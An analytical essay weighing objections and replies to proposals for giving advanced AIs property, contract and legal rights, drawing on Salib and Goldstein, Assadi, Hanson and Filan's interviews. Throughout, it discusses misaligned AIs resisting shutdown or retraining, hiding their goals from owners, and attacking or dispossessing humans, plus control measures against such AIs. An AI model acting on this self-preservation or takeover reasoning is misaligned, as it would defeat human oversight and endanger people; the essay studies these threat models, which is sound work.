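# Would a Shared Legal Order of Humans and Superintelligent AIs Last? Objections and Replies

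## What is legal coexistence between humans and AIs, and what do its critics fear?

Legal coexistence is an arrangement in which humans and advanced AIs belong to one legal order and hold rights they can enforce against each other. An AI could own a bank account, sell its work and sue a person who refused to pay, and the person could sue the AI. No country has such an arrangement. AI systems today are property, and the companies that own them may retrain, copy or delete them. Since 2009 a handful of economists, lawyers and bloggers have argued for changing this, mostly because they think it would make people safer. Their critics answer that the shared order would decay, or that it would survive but people would have little influence in it.

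Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human labour across a wide range of the economy and carry out long plans without supervision. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. An AI has misaligned goals when it pursues something that humans do not want. Such an AI need not be conscious or hostile. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

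People propose rights for AIs as a safety measure because AIs may be misaligned. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a company whose AI shares forty percent of its goals would rather own one that shares eighty percent. The company therefore has good reason to switch the first AI off or retrain it, and an AI that can foresee this has good reason to resist. Defenders of legal coexistence want to give AIs rights because an AI without them has little to lose by rebelling.

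### Which AIs, which rights, and who owns what

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant only for AIs that have goals conflicting with human goals, can reason strategically, and have "moderate power", meaning that people could not reliably control them in the long run but they would still lose something by fighting people. The writer Guive Assadi gave a simpler test in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), in which an AI qualifies if its desires persist from one context to the next. Assadi did not think Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus met it.

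Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before the first AI reaches moderate power, and perhaps as soon as an AI can use them to its own benefit. Before that point, an AI would agree to foolish bargains, much like a child, and most American states let children cancel their contracts. One customer has already talked a shop's chatbot into 80 percent off an £8,000 order. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI so strong that it could attack people with almost no loss to itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about the long run, when AIs that entered the legal order at roughly human level have become superintelligent or been replaced by superintelligent successors.

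These AIs would get private law rights, which are the rights to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for harm. Each is of little use without the others. Suppose people own all the computers, and an AI designs a vaccine for a firm in return for computing time for its own project. If the AI cannot go to court, the firm can take the vaccine and give nothing back. If it cannot own anything, its maker can confiscate whatever the firm gives it. And if anyone may destroy it without legal consequences, Salib and Goldstein note, the offers it receives will be more like threats than bargains. Assadi's version includes a right to refuse work and to earn wages for the work an AI accepts.

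Lawyers already have a tool for this in legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths* that most legal systems grant it to human beings and to a mixed class of other things, chiefly corporations but also temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman thinks that most states could extend it to AIs but that none has to, and that for now none should. One worry is that a court can trace a corporation's decisions back to the people in it, but might not be able to do the same for an AI. Another is that an AI liable for its own actions might own nothing, and its maker could use it to avoid paying for harm. The defenders propose that AIs have savings, which would reduce the second worry somewhat but not the first.

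Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should also have political rights, such as voting, free speech, assembly, and giving money to campaigns. If a vote is mainly a claim on public money, one group's gain is another's loss, and votes for AIs would do little for peace. But a human legislature might tax away everything that AIs without votes earned. Salib and Goldstein doubt this would happen, and cite foreign companies and resident non-citizens, whose property is fairly safe in most countries although they have few political rights or none. A government that taxed them to ruin would lose the benefit of trading with them. The same reasoning might not protect humans, however, because it depends on the host country wanting to trade with the foreigners, and humans may one day produce nothing to trade.

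Salib and Goldstein are firmer about withholding three rights. An AI with a right to improve itself could quickly upset the balance of power that made cooperation worthwhile. A broad right to privacy would let an AI conceal how strong it had become. And because AIs can reproduce by copying themselves, a right to reproduce could soon let them outnumber people by orders of magnitude.

Assadi says people could own anything except AIs, including land, shares, data companies and even the firms that make AIs. He compares this with the end of slavery, when people could no longer own slaves but could still own other kinds of property. AIs would own whatever they earned and could invest it in land, stocks or bonds like anyone else. When Filan pressed him for a picture of the result, Assadi agreed to one in which, by 2100 or so, after some decades of working alongside people, AIs do practically all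 the work. People would then be rentiers, living on income from the land and companies they own instead of from work.

### The defenders

In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should prefer law-abiding robots to robots with the right values. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. Experts at a workshop he attended accepted very capable robots but thought it vital that they have the right values. Hanson thought the experts had missed the main point. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper and where the law kept theft and violence in check, rather than choose one by how its people answer a survey about values.

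Hanson split the future into two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, the two can trade, and people should want the most productive partners they can get. Later, when robots are vastly more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect other people's savings. Hanson expected this to go well if the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves. But he thought it might fail if large numbers of newcomers in a democracy voted to overturn the law that lets the natives prosper, or if very unhappy newcomers revolted.

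Later writers have mostly offered reasons why AIs would obey the law. Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), added that an AI at the mercy of its owner has a motive to hide its real goals, while one with legal freedom can pursue them openly. Barnett drew on the paper by Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, which the *Virginia Law Review* published in 2026. The paper contributes a game-theoretic model in which steady trade leaves both sides better off than war. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), dropped Salib and Goldstein's assumption that AIs will want to buy human labour, and argued that AIs would spare even idle human owners for fear of weakening the system that protects the AIs' own assets. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a 2026 post that opens a series called "Classical Liberal AGI", compared AIs to working taxpayers and humans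 to pensioners. In his example, an American on a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20 percent of it to old people, feels no special love for them, and pays because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse.

These writers all propose market integration, which means bringing AIs into existing systems of property, contract and trade so that the AIs benefit from upholding those systems.

Barnett, Assadi and Patel all have ties to Mechanize, a company that sells AI laboratories simulated workplaces for training their models. Barnett co-founded it in April 2025, Patel is an investor, and Assadi is its chief of staff. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), Barnett and his co-founders said they aimed to fully automate the economy, and they based their estimate of the market on the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. A company with that aim would clearly benefit if people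 believed they could live safely and well without work. This is only a reason to check the arguments closely, and Barnett's post predates the company. Salib and Goldstein list only university and research positions, including roles at the Center for AI Safety, a group best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

### The objections

A commenter on Barnett's post immediately objected that a misaligned AI will look for ways to violate any limits lawmakers set. For example, an AI that is allowed to own property but forbidden to start a pandemic could still start one in secret if it expected to end up richer and thought it would probably escape detection. Barnett replied that for most goals, including making paperclips, working and buying is a better plan than crime, at least for an AI of about human ability. That qualification is important because a much more capable AI may not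 have to worry about prison or deactivation, as one of human ability would.

That exchange was about AIs that break the law. The objections to legal coexistence as a lasting order mostly do not need them to.

One fear is that people could lose what they own by lawful means. A legislature can expropriate people, which means taking their property without full compensation, and it might need only a tax or a new rule about land to do so. The underlying worry, which Filan put to Assadi, is that property rights are useful because they let productive people plan and invest, which gives nobody much reason to extend them to owners who produce nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept a version of this worry, saying that their scheme stops protecting people once human labour is worth nothing to AIs.

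Another fear is that AIs could multiply much faster than people. Human populations grow slowly because raising children takes years of effort, while AI populations could grow as fast as someone can supply chips and electricity. Even if every copy obeyed the law, the copies might still bid against people for land and energy, or outvote them if AIs had votes. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight. Such a ban would have to be enforced against everyone who profits from another copy, including some human employers.

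AIs might also agree among themselves to leave people out. Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. He argues against three alternatives that AIs might settle on instead: property for a single superintelligence, property only for AIs with superhuman skill at coordination, and property only for AIs. Critics reply that a winning coalition, one strong enough to impose its decisions on everyone else, might not need any human members.

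The last objection is that people could keep every title and office and decide nothing. De facto control is the power to determine what happens, whoever holds the legal title or office, and people can lose it in quite ordinary ways while keeping the title. The legal article *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The A-corp is meant to make AI agents answerable to the law, but it would also let human owners sign for decisions they did not make and could not follow. A commenter under Patel's post argued that humans would lose control through the state, capital and culture: governments would no longer depend on human workers as their base of power, owning shares would not prevent the loss, and people in a culture that ran on AI thinking would be persuaded to cede control. Chesterman asks whether humans would still decide who counts as a legal person if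 AIs became legal persons themselves.

### Breakdown or handover

Critics fear two different failures. The legal order could be unstable, meaning that it breaks down and AIs stop honouring people's rights, whether by using force or by rewriting the law. Or it could be a disguised handover, meaning that it lasts and people keep their rights, wealth and lives, but lose their influence over the future. This loss is called disempowerment, and it can happen without anyone becoming poorer.

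Critics who fear exclusion by a coalition predict instability, while those who fear control hidden behind human titles predict a handover. The scenarios in the other two objections could end in either. Courts might keep operating while human holdings shrank to almost nothing, which would make it hard to date the end of coexistence.

The distinction matters because evidence for one failure may count against the other. Suppose a historian found a class of landowners who lost all their power but went on collecting rent for three hundred years. That would be evidence against instability, since it would show that the strong can leave idle owners alone for a long time. It would also be what someone who fears a handover expects. If AIs instead expropriated people, that would suggest that human titles still constrained the AIs in some way, and so were not empty. A critic can consistently hold both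 views only by arguing that a long handover comes first and a breakdown follows, when people who control nothing cannot defend what they own.

The two sides also disagree about whether a handover would be a failure. In a 2009 post, Hanson looked forward to a "comfortable if not central place for humans to watch it all in wonder", an outcome that a critic who fears disempowerment would count as a loss.

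## Would AIs go on trading with people once they surpass them at every job?

Salib and Goldstein think AIs might go on trading with people after surpassing them at every job, and for much longer than most people expect. They rely on a game-theoretic model in which steady trade is worth more to both sides than war, and on the theory of comparative advantage, which implies that people could still have something to sell to an AI that is better at everything. The theory is sound within its limits, but it is much less clear that people would earn enough from this trade to live on.

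### Why trade could beat war

The game has two players, all people and all AIs. Each can either attack, by trying to disable the other for good, or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000, because the war destroys much of what they are fighting over. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If the AIs expect people to stay peaceful, they do better by attacking (5,000 instead of 3,000), and the same is true if they expect people to attack (1,000 instead of nothing). People face the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein think it describes a world in which AIs have no rights.

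A law against deleting AIs would not reliably fix this. Suppose the law lets people exploit an AI but not destroy it, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Because people lose whatever the AI gains from such a law, Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to doubt that people would keep to it.

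Trade can make both sides better off. Without enforceable contracts, though, swapping a vaccine for computing time is a small prisoner's dilemma in which a party that takes the goods without delivering its side gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If a court penalizes cheats, cheating earns only 2 while honest dealing earns 3, so both sides deal honestly. A gain of 3 is tiny next to the 5,000 from a war, but a war happens only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds, each trader has earned 5,001.

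| What the two sides do | Payoffs without AI rights | Payoffs with contracts and long-run trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the victim | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the victim |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Contracts make peace possible in this game but don't guarantee it. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. Mutual trade is now an equilibrium too. Salib and Goldstein call this an assurance game because each side wants to trade if it is sure enough that the other will.

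The more trade is worth, the less confident an AI needs to be that people will not attack. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if trade is worth 5,001 in total, an AI should trade only if it is 99.9 percent confident. At 6,000 it needs 50 percent confidence, and at 10,000 about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein expect the total to be far above 5,000. They also think that granting rights early would give AIs some of this confidence, since people would be giving up profits they could have extracted from weak AIs, and AIs could take that as a sign that people were sincere.

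### Patience and the size of the prize

The figure of 1,667 rounds ignores discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general just mean more rounds. That is true only if the AI is very patient. Let *d* be the value today of one unit received next round. Endless trade at 3 a round is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the 5,000 from war only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade needs about 3,583 rounds to overtake war. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so it never overtakes war.

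How demanding this is depends on how long a round lasts. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a June 2025 podcast interview with Filan, Salib described the two sides in the model as choosing between war and trade every day. With daily rounds, a *d* of 0.9994 means discounting the future by about 20 percent a year. An otherwise patient AI would then keep trading unless it thought the trade had more than about a one-in-five chance of ending each year. With yearly rounds, a one-in-1,667 chance would be enough to make it attack.

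I would not read much into the exact threshold, because the payoffs are only illustrative.

The appendix uses smaller numbers, with which three rounds of trade are enough. The argument requires the gain from one round, divided by the prize for a successful attack, to exceed the fraction by which the AI discounts future value each round.

Another problem is that Salib and Goldstein fix the total payoff from attacking. An attacker ends the game with 5,000 whenever it strikes, even if it has already earned 6,000 from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep its earnings and take its victim's savings as well. If so, the example in the appendix fails. There, trade yields 4 a round and a surprise attack yields 10, so three rounds of trade are better than attacking. But an AI that traded twice, kept its 8 and then attacked would have 18, compared with 12 for trading in all three rounds. Each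 side would therefore plan to attack in the last round. Expecting this, each would want to attack a round earlier, and the same reasoning would repeat back to the first round. The main argument avoids this problem by assuming that nobody knows which round is the last.

It does not avoid the problem that the prize grows. Suppose people save the 3 they earn each round and an attacker could seize all their savings. An AI with a *d* of 0.9995 values endless trade at 6,000, and after 334 rounds the prize is worth more than that. Defenders can answer that richer partners usually trade more, so the gain from each round would grow too. This reply is fair if people's work becomes more valuable to AIs as both get richer, but that is the point in dispute.

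Salib and Goldstein have evidence that trade discourages violence among people. They cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other, and a randomised trial in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, neither side could do all of the other's work at lower cost.

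### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein expect people to stay better than AIs at some jobs for a while, perhaps those that require manual dexterity. Eventually, they think, AIs will be more efficient than people at every task that AIs value. Their argument for continued trade then depends on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage at a task if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if they are worse at it. The opportunity cost is the value of what they give up to do the task.

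Their example is a lawyer, Alice, who bills clients $1,000 an hour, and an accountant, Betty, who would take an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and charge $300. Alice is a tax specialist and could do it in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower.

An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It could maintain its own servers better than any person, but the chips it used to steer repair robots would not be finding primes. The better it got at finding primes, the more of them it would give up by using its chips for anything else. It might therefore offer people something it can easily produce, perhaps a vaccine formula, in exchange for looking after the servers.

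Unlike Alice, the AI is not short of time, since it can copy itself. The argument therefore works only if the AI is short of something else that people use little of. An AI short of advanced chips may want to hire people, since they do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would do the work itself because it needs less energy for the job than a person does. Salib and Goldstein accept that this AI's best course would be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

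They hope that a very capable AI would solve this by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource again. This may only postpone the difficulty. AIs that surpass people at every job can also run chip factories. The energy, materials and land needed to make and run chips then limit how many there are, and people need most of those resources too.

### What the trade would pay

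Even where comparative advantage holds, it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile at some price. Betty can charge at most $500 for the tax return, because Alice would lose that much by doing it herself. If Alice's hourly fee stays the same but she becomes fast enough to do a return in one minute, Betty can get at most about $17 for an hour's work. If a return takes Alice one second, Betty can get less than 30 cents. Betty still has the comparative advantage, and Alice would still gain by hiring her for 20 cents, but Betty could not live on 20 cents an hour.

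Human wages would not fall if AI time became more valuable as fast as AIs got quicker at the jobs people do. This is roughly what Salib and Goldstein have in mind when they suggest that AIs might pay well for server maintenance. But if AIs can make more chips, the price of an hour on a chip should fall towards the cost of building and powering the chip, and so should the most anyone would pay a person to save that hour.

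Some economic models suggest the same. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, proves that AGI can accumulate without limit if the cost of adding more of it rises less than proportionally. AI labour would then not stay scarce, and people have something to sell only because it is scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) describes an early period in which AGI makes workers more productive and a later one in which it replaces them and wages collapse. Both assume that people own the AGI, but an AI that owned itself would compete for the same jobs.

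Some economic evidence also supports Salib and Goldstein. When machines make some goods very cheap, the sectors that still depend on slow human labour can take up a larger share of the economy, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more efficient in the twentieth century. They also cite a consensus among economists that capital and labour have so far complemented each other, since labour's share of income has not fallen as it would have if machines had replaced workers. But this evidence comes from machines that left people with jobs only people could do, so it is weak evidence about machines that can do every job.

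In the interview, Filan raised the problem of wages. He said that Barnett, a prominent defender of freedom for AIs, thought pay below subsistence very plausible, though Filan had not read the argument. He also doubted that hiring people would be worth the trouble. A superintelligence might have server racks so finely tuned that a cleaner would have to use one kind of broom on some parts and a different kind on others, and explaining this might take more effort than doing the job. Salib agreed that all of this could happen. If far more people wanted the work than AIs needed, he said, pay would fall almost to zero and everybody would die. He wanted economists to find out which outcome was more likely.

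Salib and Goldstein also say plainly in the paper that their scheme fails once human labour is worthless. AIs might still buy land or minerals from people, and a war would destroy some of what they wanted to buy, so trade in resources could keep the peace for a time. Once the AIs had bought what they wanted, they would again do best by seizing the rest. Assadi tries to avoid relying on the value of human labour by arguing that AIs would spare idle owners to protect the AIs' own property.

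### If both sides can see the end coming

If both sides know when a scheme will fail, it can fail much earlier. Filan compared the situation to the early Cold War and to an argument he attributed, from memory, to the mathematician John von Neumann: if America was going to bomb Russia tomorrow, why not today? AIs are easier to improve than people, so both sides might expect AIs to become strong enough to take everything. People would then want to strike before that happened, and AIs would want to strike before people did. Trade could make things worse, because an AI that receives computer chips in return for medical treatment might use them to prepare for war.

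Salib said that people should be "medium worried" about this. He accepted that a predictable end to trade in the near future would probably mean war now, but thought an end two million years away might not matter. He pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting any serious military barrier, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. The comparison supports his point that war harms even the stronger side. But Guatemalans grow coffee that Americans want, so it doesn't answer Filan's question about what happens when people have nothing to sell that AIs want.

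Salib's position therefore depends on what each side believes about the future. He said it mattered a lot that the end of comparative advantage not be obvious. Filan asked whether people should avoid looking into it, and Salib replied that one option would be to leave the question alone and hope that AIs did not work it out either. Relying on that hope would be unwise, because a superintelligence would be better than people at economic forecasting. Salib favored finding out more.

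Salib also suggested a more practical answer, using the years when trade is clearly worthwhile to shape what comes after. An AI might have to accept limits on the speed of AI progress as a condition of keeping its rights. It would give up a chance of a larger gain later for a safer one now. Whether it agreed would depend on how it rated its chances in a war. Salib conceded that if it refused, both sides would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

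### Low, moderate and high power

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three levels of power. People can reliably control low-power AIs, however much the two sides' interests conflict, and rights make little difference to the danger from them. High-power AIs could reliably overpower humanity with or without rights: "We are dead either way." Rights matter for moderate-power AIs, which also have something to gain from trade.

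A superintelligent AI would not automatically be at the top level. It could ignore the losses from war only if its weapons took few resources to make, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to respond, even by destroying what the AI wanted to capture. It could ignore the benefits of trade only if almost nothing constrained what it could do. Salib and Goldstein think this leaves a wide middle range. However, an AI short of energy would have no reason to hire people far less able than itself, so only the losses from war would deter it from attacking them.

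The destructiveness of war also protects people less as AIs grow stronger. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peace that gives them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90 percent, they can expect 72 percent from a war and people can expect 8. Both sides still prefer a deal, but people might have to settle for anything above 8 percent, so peace could last while their share shrank.

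Rights might help a moderate-power AI reach the next level of power, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself smarter. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI would attack at once if it had no rights, so granting them would at worst delay the war. They admit that a later war might be harder to win, and they propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could ban unsupervised self-improvement, forbid AIs to get better at tasks where people still have an advantage, and require them to report how they use their computing power. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than it would hurt people. These measures would help most while people could still check whether AIs were complying.

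### Whether growth could make up for lost wages

In a second paper, *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein further argue that people would benefit from the arrangement. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* gives a short version of the argument. Salib and Goldstein compare AIs without rights to serfs and slaves, who have little reason to work hard or invent anything because someone else takes the proceeds. Owners also put unfree workers in the wrong jobs. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let its best models work for Anthropic, even if they would be more useful there. The historical evidence includes a study that found Russia's abolition of serfdom raised its total output by nearly 18 percent.

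Free AIs would keep part of what they produced, but the economy would grow faster. If AIs consumed half of all resources, people would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. With growth two percentage points higher, that would take about 35 years. This assumes that people's share stays at half. If their share halved every time the economy doubled, they would gain nothing from growth, however fast. The comparison with serfdom is also uncertain, because a landlord could not retrain a serf to want to work, and AI companies try to do something like that with their models. Windfall Trust's post argues, however, that coercing and monitoring AGIs would be harder and more expensive than coercing people.

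To keep people's share up, the post proposes taxing large fortunes, including those of AIs, and redistributing the money. This is in tension with the case for peace through trade. When Filan asked about letting AI companies take a cut of what their AIs earn, Salib said that any tax on AI transactions makes cooperation a little less valuable and could lead to war where peace is only just worthwhile. A tax that supports people who sell nothing is also a pure transfer from AIs to people. Salib and Goldstein reject a bare right not to be deleted partly because it is a transfer from people to AIs, and they do not expect people to keep a promise that benefits only the other side.

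## Would AIs respect idle people's property for fear of being dispossessed next?

If Assadi is right that AIs would respect idle people's property to protect their own, people could be safe without jobs, weapons or AIs' affection. The main doubt is whether a working AI would feel threatened if idle people lost their property. The argument also depends on AI improving slowly enough for many different AIs to build up savings under human law, and evidence from November 2026 makes that less certain than it was when Assadi wrote.

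### Why taking from people might frighten AIs

Guive Assadi starts from the claim that every complex economy depends on secure property. He explained to Filan that ownership settles who may use what, so a homeowner does not have to go door to door each night looking for an empty house. It also rewards effort, because someone who keeps a restaurant's profits has more reason to run it well than someone on a fixed salary. An economy run by AIs would also need to settle who may use what and reward effort, so AIs would want property too.

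Assadi argues that property stays secure because owners have settled on it as a focal point. He thinks this does not depend on affection, shared values, military strength or even direct trade. He also doubts that respect for property is part of human nature. Many hunter-gatherer bands made skilled hunters share their kill, and ridiculed, shunned or eventually murdered those who refused. If people learned to respect property because of their circumstances, AIs in similar circumstances might learn to respect it too.

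The last premise is that taking one group's property makes every owner less confident of keeping their own. AIs that saw other AIs seize human property would wonder whether they were next. Even an AI that felt safe would be worse off, because frightened owners work and invest less, which leaves less to buy. Assadi concludes that AIs would protect people who live entirely on income from their property.

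He adds that this works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by changing to some other arrangement. For a rough calculation, suppose AIs own 90 percent of the world's wealth, people own 10 percent, and the AIs could seize the people's share without a fight and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI would become a ninth richer. But if the seizure also meant that an AI might later lose everything, it would be a bad bet once the chance of that passed 10 percent. This threshold equals the people's share of all wealth, so it would be 1 percent if they owned 1 percent and 50 percent if they owned half. On this reasoning, AIs would be harder to deter the more people owned, and people would be in most danger while they were still rich.

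Assadi uses Alaska as an illustration. Excluding federal land and buildings, property there is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other forty-nine states could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because nobody's property would seem safe after such a seizure. He told Filan that he meant this as a hypothetical, not as evidence.

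### Would working AIs see themselves in idle people?

Filan replied that Alaskans would fight back, and that people in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans. If Congress could take everything in Alaska, it is hard to see what would keep Wyoming safe. The line between AIs that do all the work and people who do none is much clearer. AIs could adopt the rule that the law protects whoever is productive. They would still know who owned what and have a reason to work and invest. An AI would have nothing to fear from the rule as long as it stayed productive.

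This objection accepts everything Assadi says about the usefulness of property. It denies only that the benefits depend on including people who produce nothing.

Assadi's main historical evidence is inconclusive. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants, banned private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. By the figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, soon after leaving the First World War in ruins, and we cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to the policy rather than the fighting.

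Even if the policy caused most of the damage, it took property from nearly everyone, including the people who grew the food. A peasant who expects to lose any surplus has no reason to grow one, so the harvest would shrink even if nobody took other people's losses as a warning. But an heir who lives on dividends without working cannot respond to a seizure by working less.

Later events fit Assadi's argument less well. Within a few years Lenin retreated, and peasants could again sell their surplus and traders could open shops. Output recovered through the 1920s even though the old landlords did not get their estates back. The economy seems to have needed security for the people who were producing things, but not for the former owners.

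A defender of Assadi could point out that the peasants were dispossessed next. They seized the landlords' estates in 1917, and from 1929 Stalin's government forced them to give up their own land to collective farms. Respecting the landlords' property might have served the peasants better in the long run, but fear of losing their own did not stop them from taking the estates.

Assadi's other example has the same weakness. He alludes to the poem by the Lutheran pastor Martin Niemöller that begins "first they came for". Assadi notes that Niemöller at first supported Hitler, and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Niemöller learned that protecting himself meant defending other people's rights, but only after the regime had taken those rights away. AIs might see further ahead than he did, and Assadi's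 argument depends on their doing so.

### If every AI expects to become obsolete

Assadi answered Filan by imagining three types of AI, A, B and C, ranked from weakest to strongest. All three have work to do, but people don't. If the AIs seize people's property because people are useless, type A will notice that better models may one day make it useless too. It will then be living on its savings, as people were. A rule that only the productive may keep property is bad for anyone who plans to retire, and Assadi compared it to the old slogan "He who does not work, neither shall he eat".

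This is a good reply because it gives a productive AI a selfish reason to protect idle owners. Filan found it plausible, but pointed out that it assumes AI progress will continue after people become obsolete, and that the new AIs will be different enough from the old ones that the old ones lose out.

An AI might avoid obsolescence by upgrading itself. Assadi asked why people could not do the same, perhaps as digital emulations of human brains. Filan thought that AIs would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can design them to be upgraded and can keep full records of their training, whereas the human brain evolved without either advantage. Assadi replied that upgrading people would not have to be as cheap as upgrading AIs, only cheap enough to be worth doing. But people who could keep up by upgrading would have work, so this reply does not address people who stay idle.

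Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire, as some company founders work very hard for ten years to enjoy the money later. He did not want his argument to depend on this, and Filan pointed out that a company building an AI to do a job would prefer one that did not want to stop.

Filan could also imagine progress ending once engineers had found every improvement that physics allows. Assadi answered that the best AI for a job could still change with fashion. The AIs that were best at making one kind of children's bracelet might lose their market when the fad passed, even if no other AI was cleverer.

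If AIs knew when progress would end, the fear of being dispossessed next would stop protecting people well before then. The last and best generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, so it could take from every obsolete owner, whether human or AI. The generation before it would expect this and would gain nothing by sparing people. Trade has the same problem when both sides know which round is the last. As with trade, the argument still holds if nobody knows when the end will come.

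Assadi has a separate argument about AIs that never become obsolete. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs doing 40 percent and people doing none. Assadi said that if the top AIs dispossessed people, the weaker ones might fear for themselves and go on something like a general strike, or at least demand higher pay. Filan replied that the top AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, so conquest would tempt them more than it tempts people. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, since a data centre is much easier to ruin than land. He added that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive work, so top AIs that destroyed them would only have to build more. They agreed that it was an open question how well AIs could protect their computers.

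### Whether restraint would buy protection

Assadi's argument assumes that AIs have something to lose when they become obsolete. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's example, which wants only to discover prime numbers, could spend its pay on computing time as it earned it, so better AIs would find nothing left to take when they replaced it. An AI that wants paperclips would have something to lose, because later AIs could melt its paperclips down. The argument therefore works best for AIs that save, or that want things that stay valuable to others.

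It also assumes that by sparing people, an AI makes its own successors more likely to spare it. Filan objected that people who expect AIs to surpass them have the same sort of reason to treat weaker creatures well, yet most of them still eat pork. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about the example they set for future AIs, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. He added that animals also kill one another, so people who kill them aren't breaking a rule that the animals keep. Filan replied that vegetarians are still a minority among people who work on AI risk, who think about this more than anyone.

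That exchange was half a joke, but there are few real cases of a group that expects something stronger to replace it. If hardly anyone in that position changes how they treat the weak, it may be because they doubt their successors will care. The same doubt could lead an AI to take people's property now and accept whatever comes later.

The AIs could also protect the property of everyone who works or has ever worked. An obsolete AI would then keep its savings, and so would a person who had saved from a job. But most people could still be left unprotected, because by 2100 most human owners might be heirs who had never worked. This rule answers both Filan's objection and Assadi's reply. To reject it, a defender of the shared legal order would have to show that AIs could not trust one another to stop at dispossessing the heirs.

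A seizure could also begin without every AI agreeing to it. Filan worried that each of many AIs might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take human property, and that once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police one another, as he thought the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Existing legal systems survive many thefts because most owners want the thieves caught, but it is disputed whether AIs would want that when the victims were human.

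### Why the argument needs many AIs arriving gradually

Assadi considers three rival focal points. Two involve groups of AIs, and depend on whether AIs could act together and would deny property to humans but not to one another. The third, property for a single superintelligence, is the hardest for him to answer because it removes the problem that property solves. An AI that could do everything by itself would need no other workers or investors, and nobody would be left to fear being dispossessed next. He writes that an AI able to kill everyone and build advanced nanotechnology in three days would have no practical reason not to steal everything.

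AIs would have more reason to respect idle people's property if they arrived gradually. A gradual arrival makes it more likely that many AIs of different abilities will exist, so that some always have a reason to fear the next generation. It also gives AIs time to earn wages and buy assets under human law while they still need people. By the time they no longer needed people, their own savings would depend on that law.

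Assadi expects this period to be long because AI abilities are uneven. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Models show a similar pattern, but abilities that go together in people do not always go together in AIs. In January 2026, the best models could beat almost all professional programmers at competitive programming but still struggled to book a flight. He therefore doubts that AIs will go all at once from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to benefit from it.

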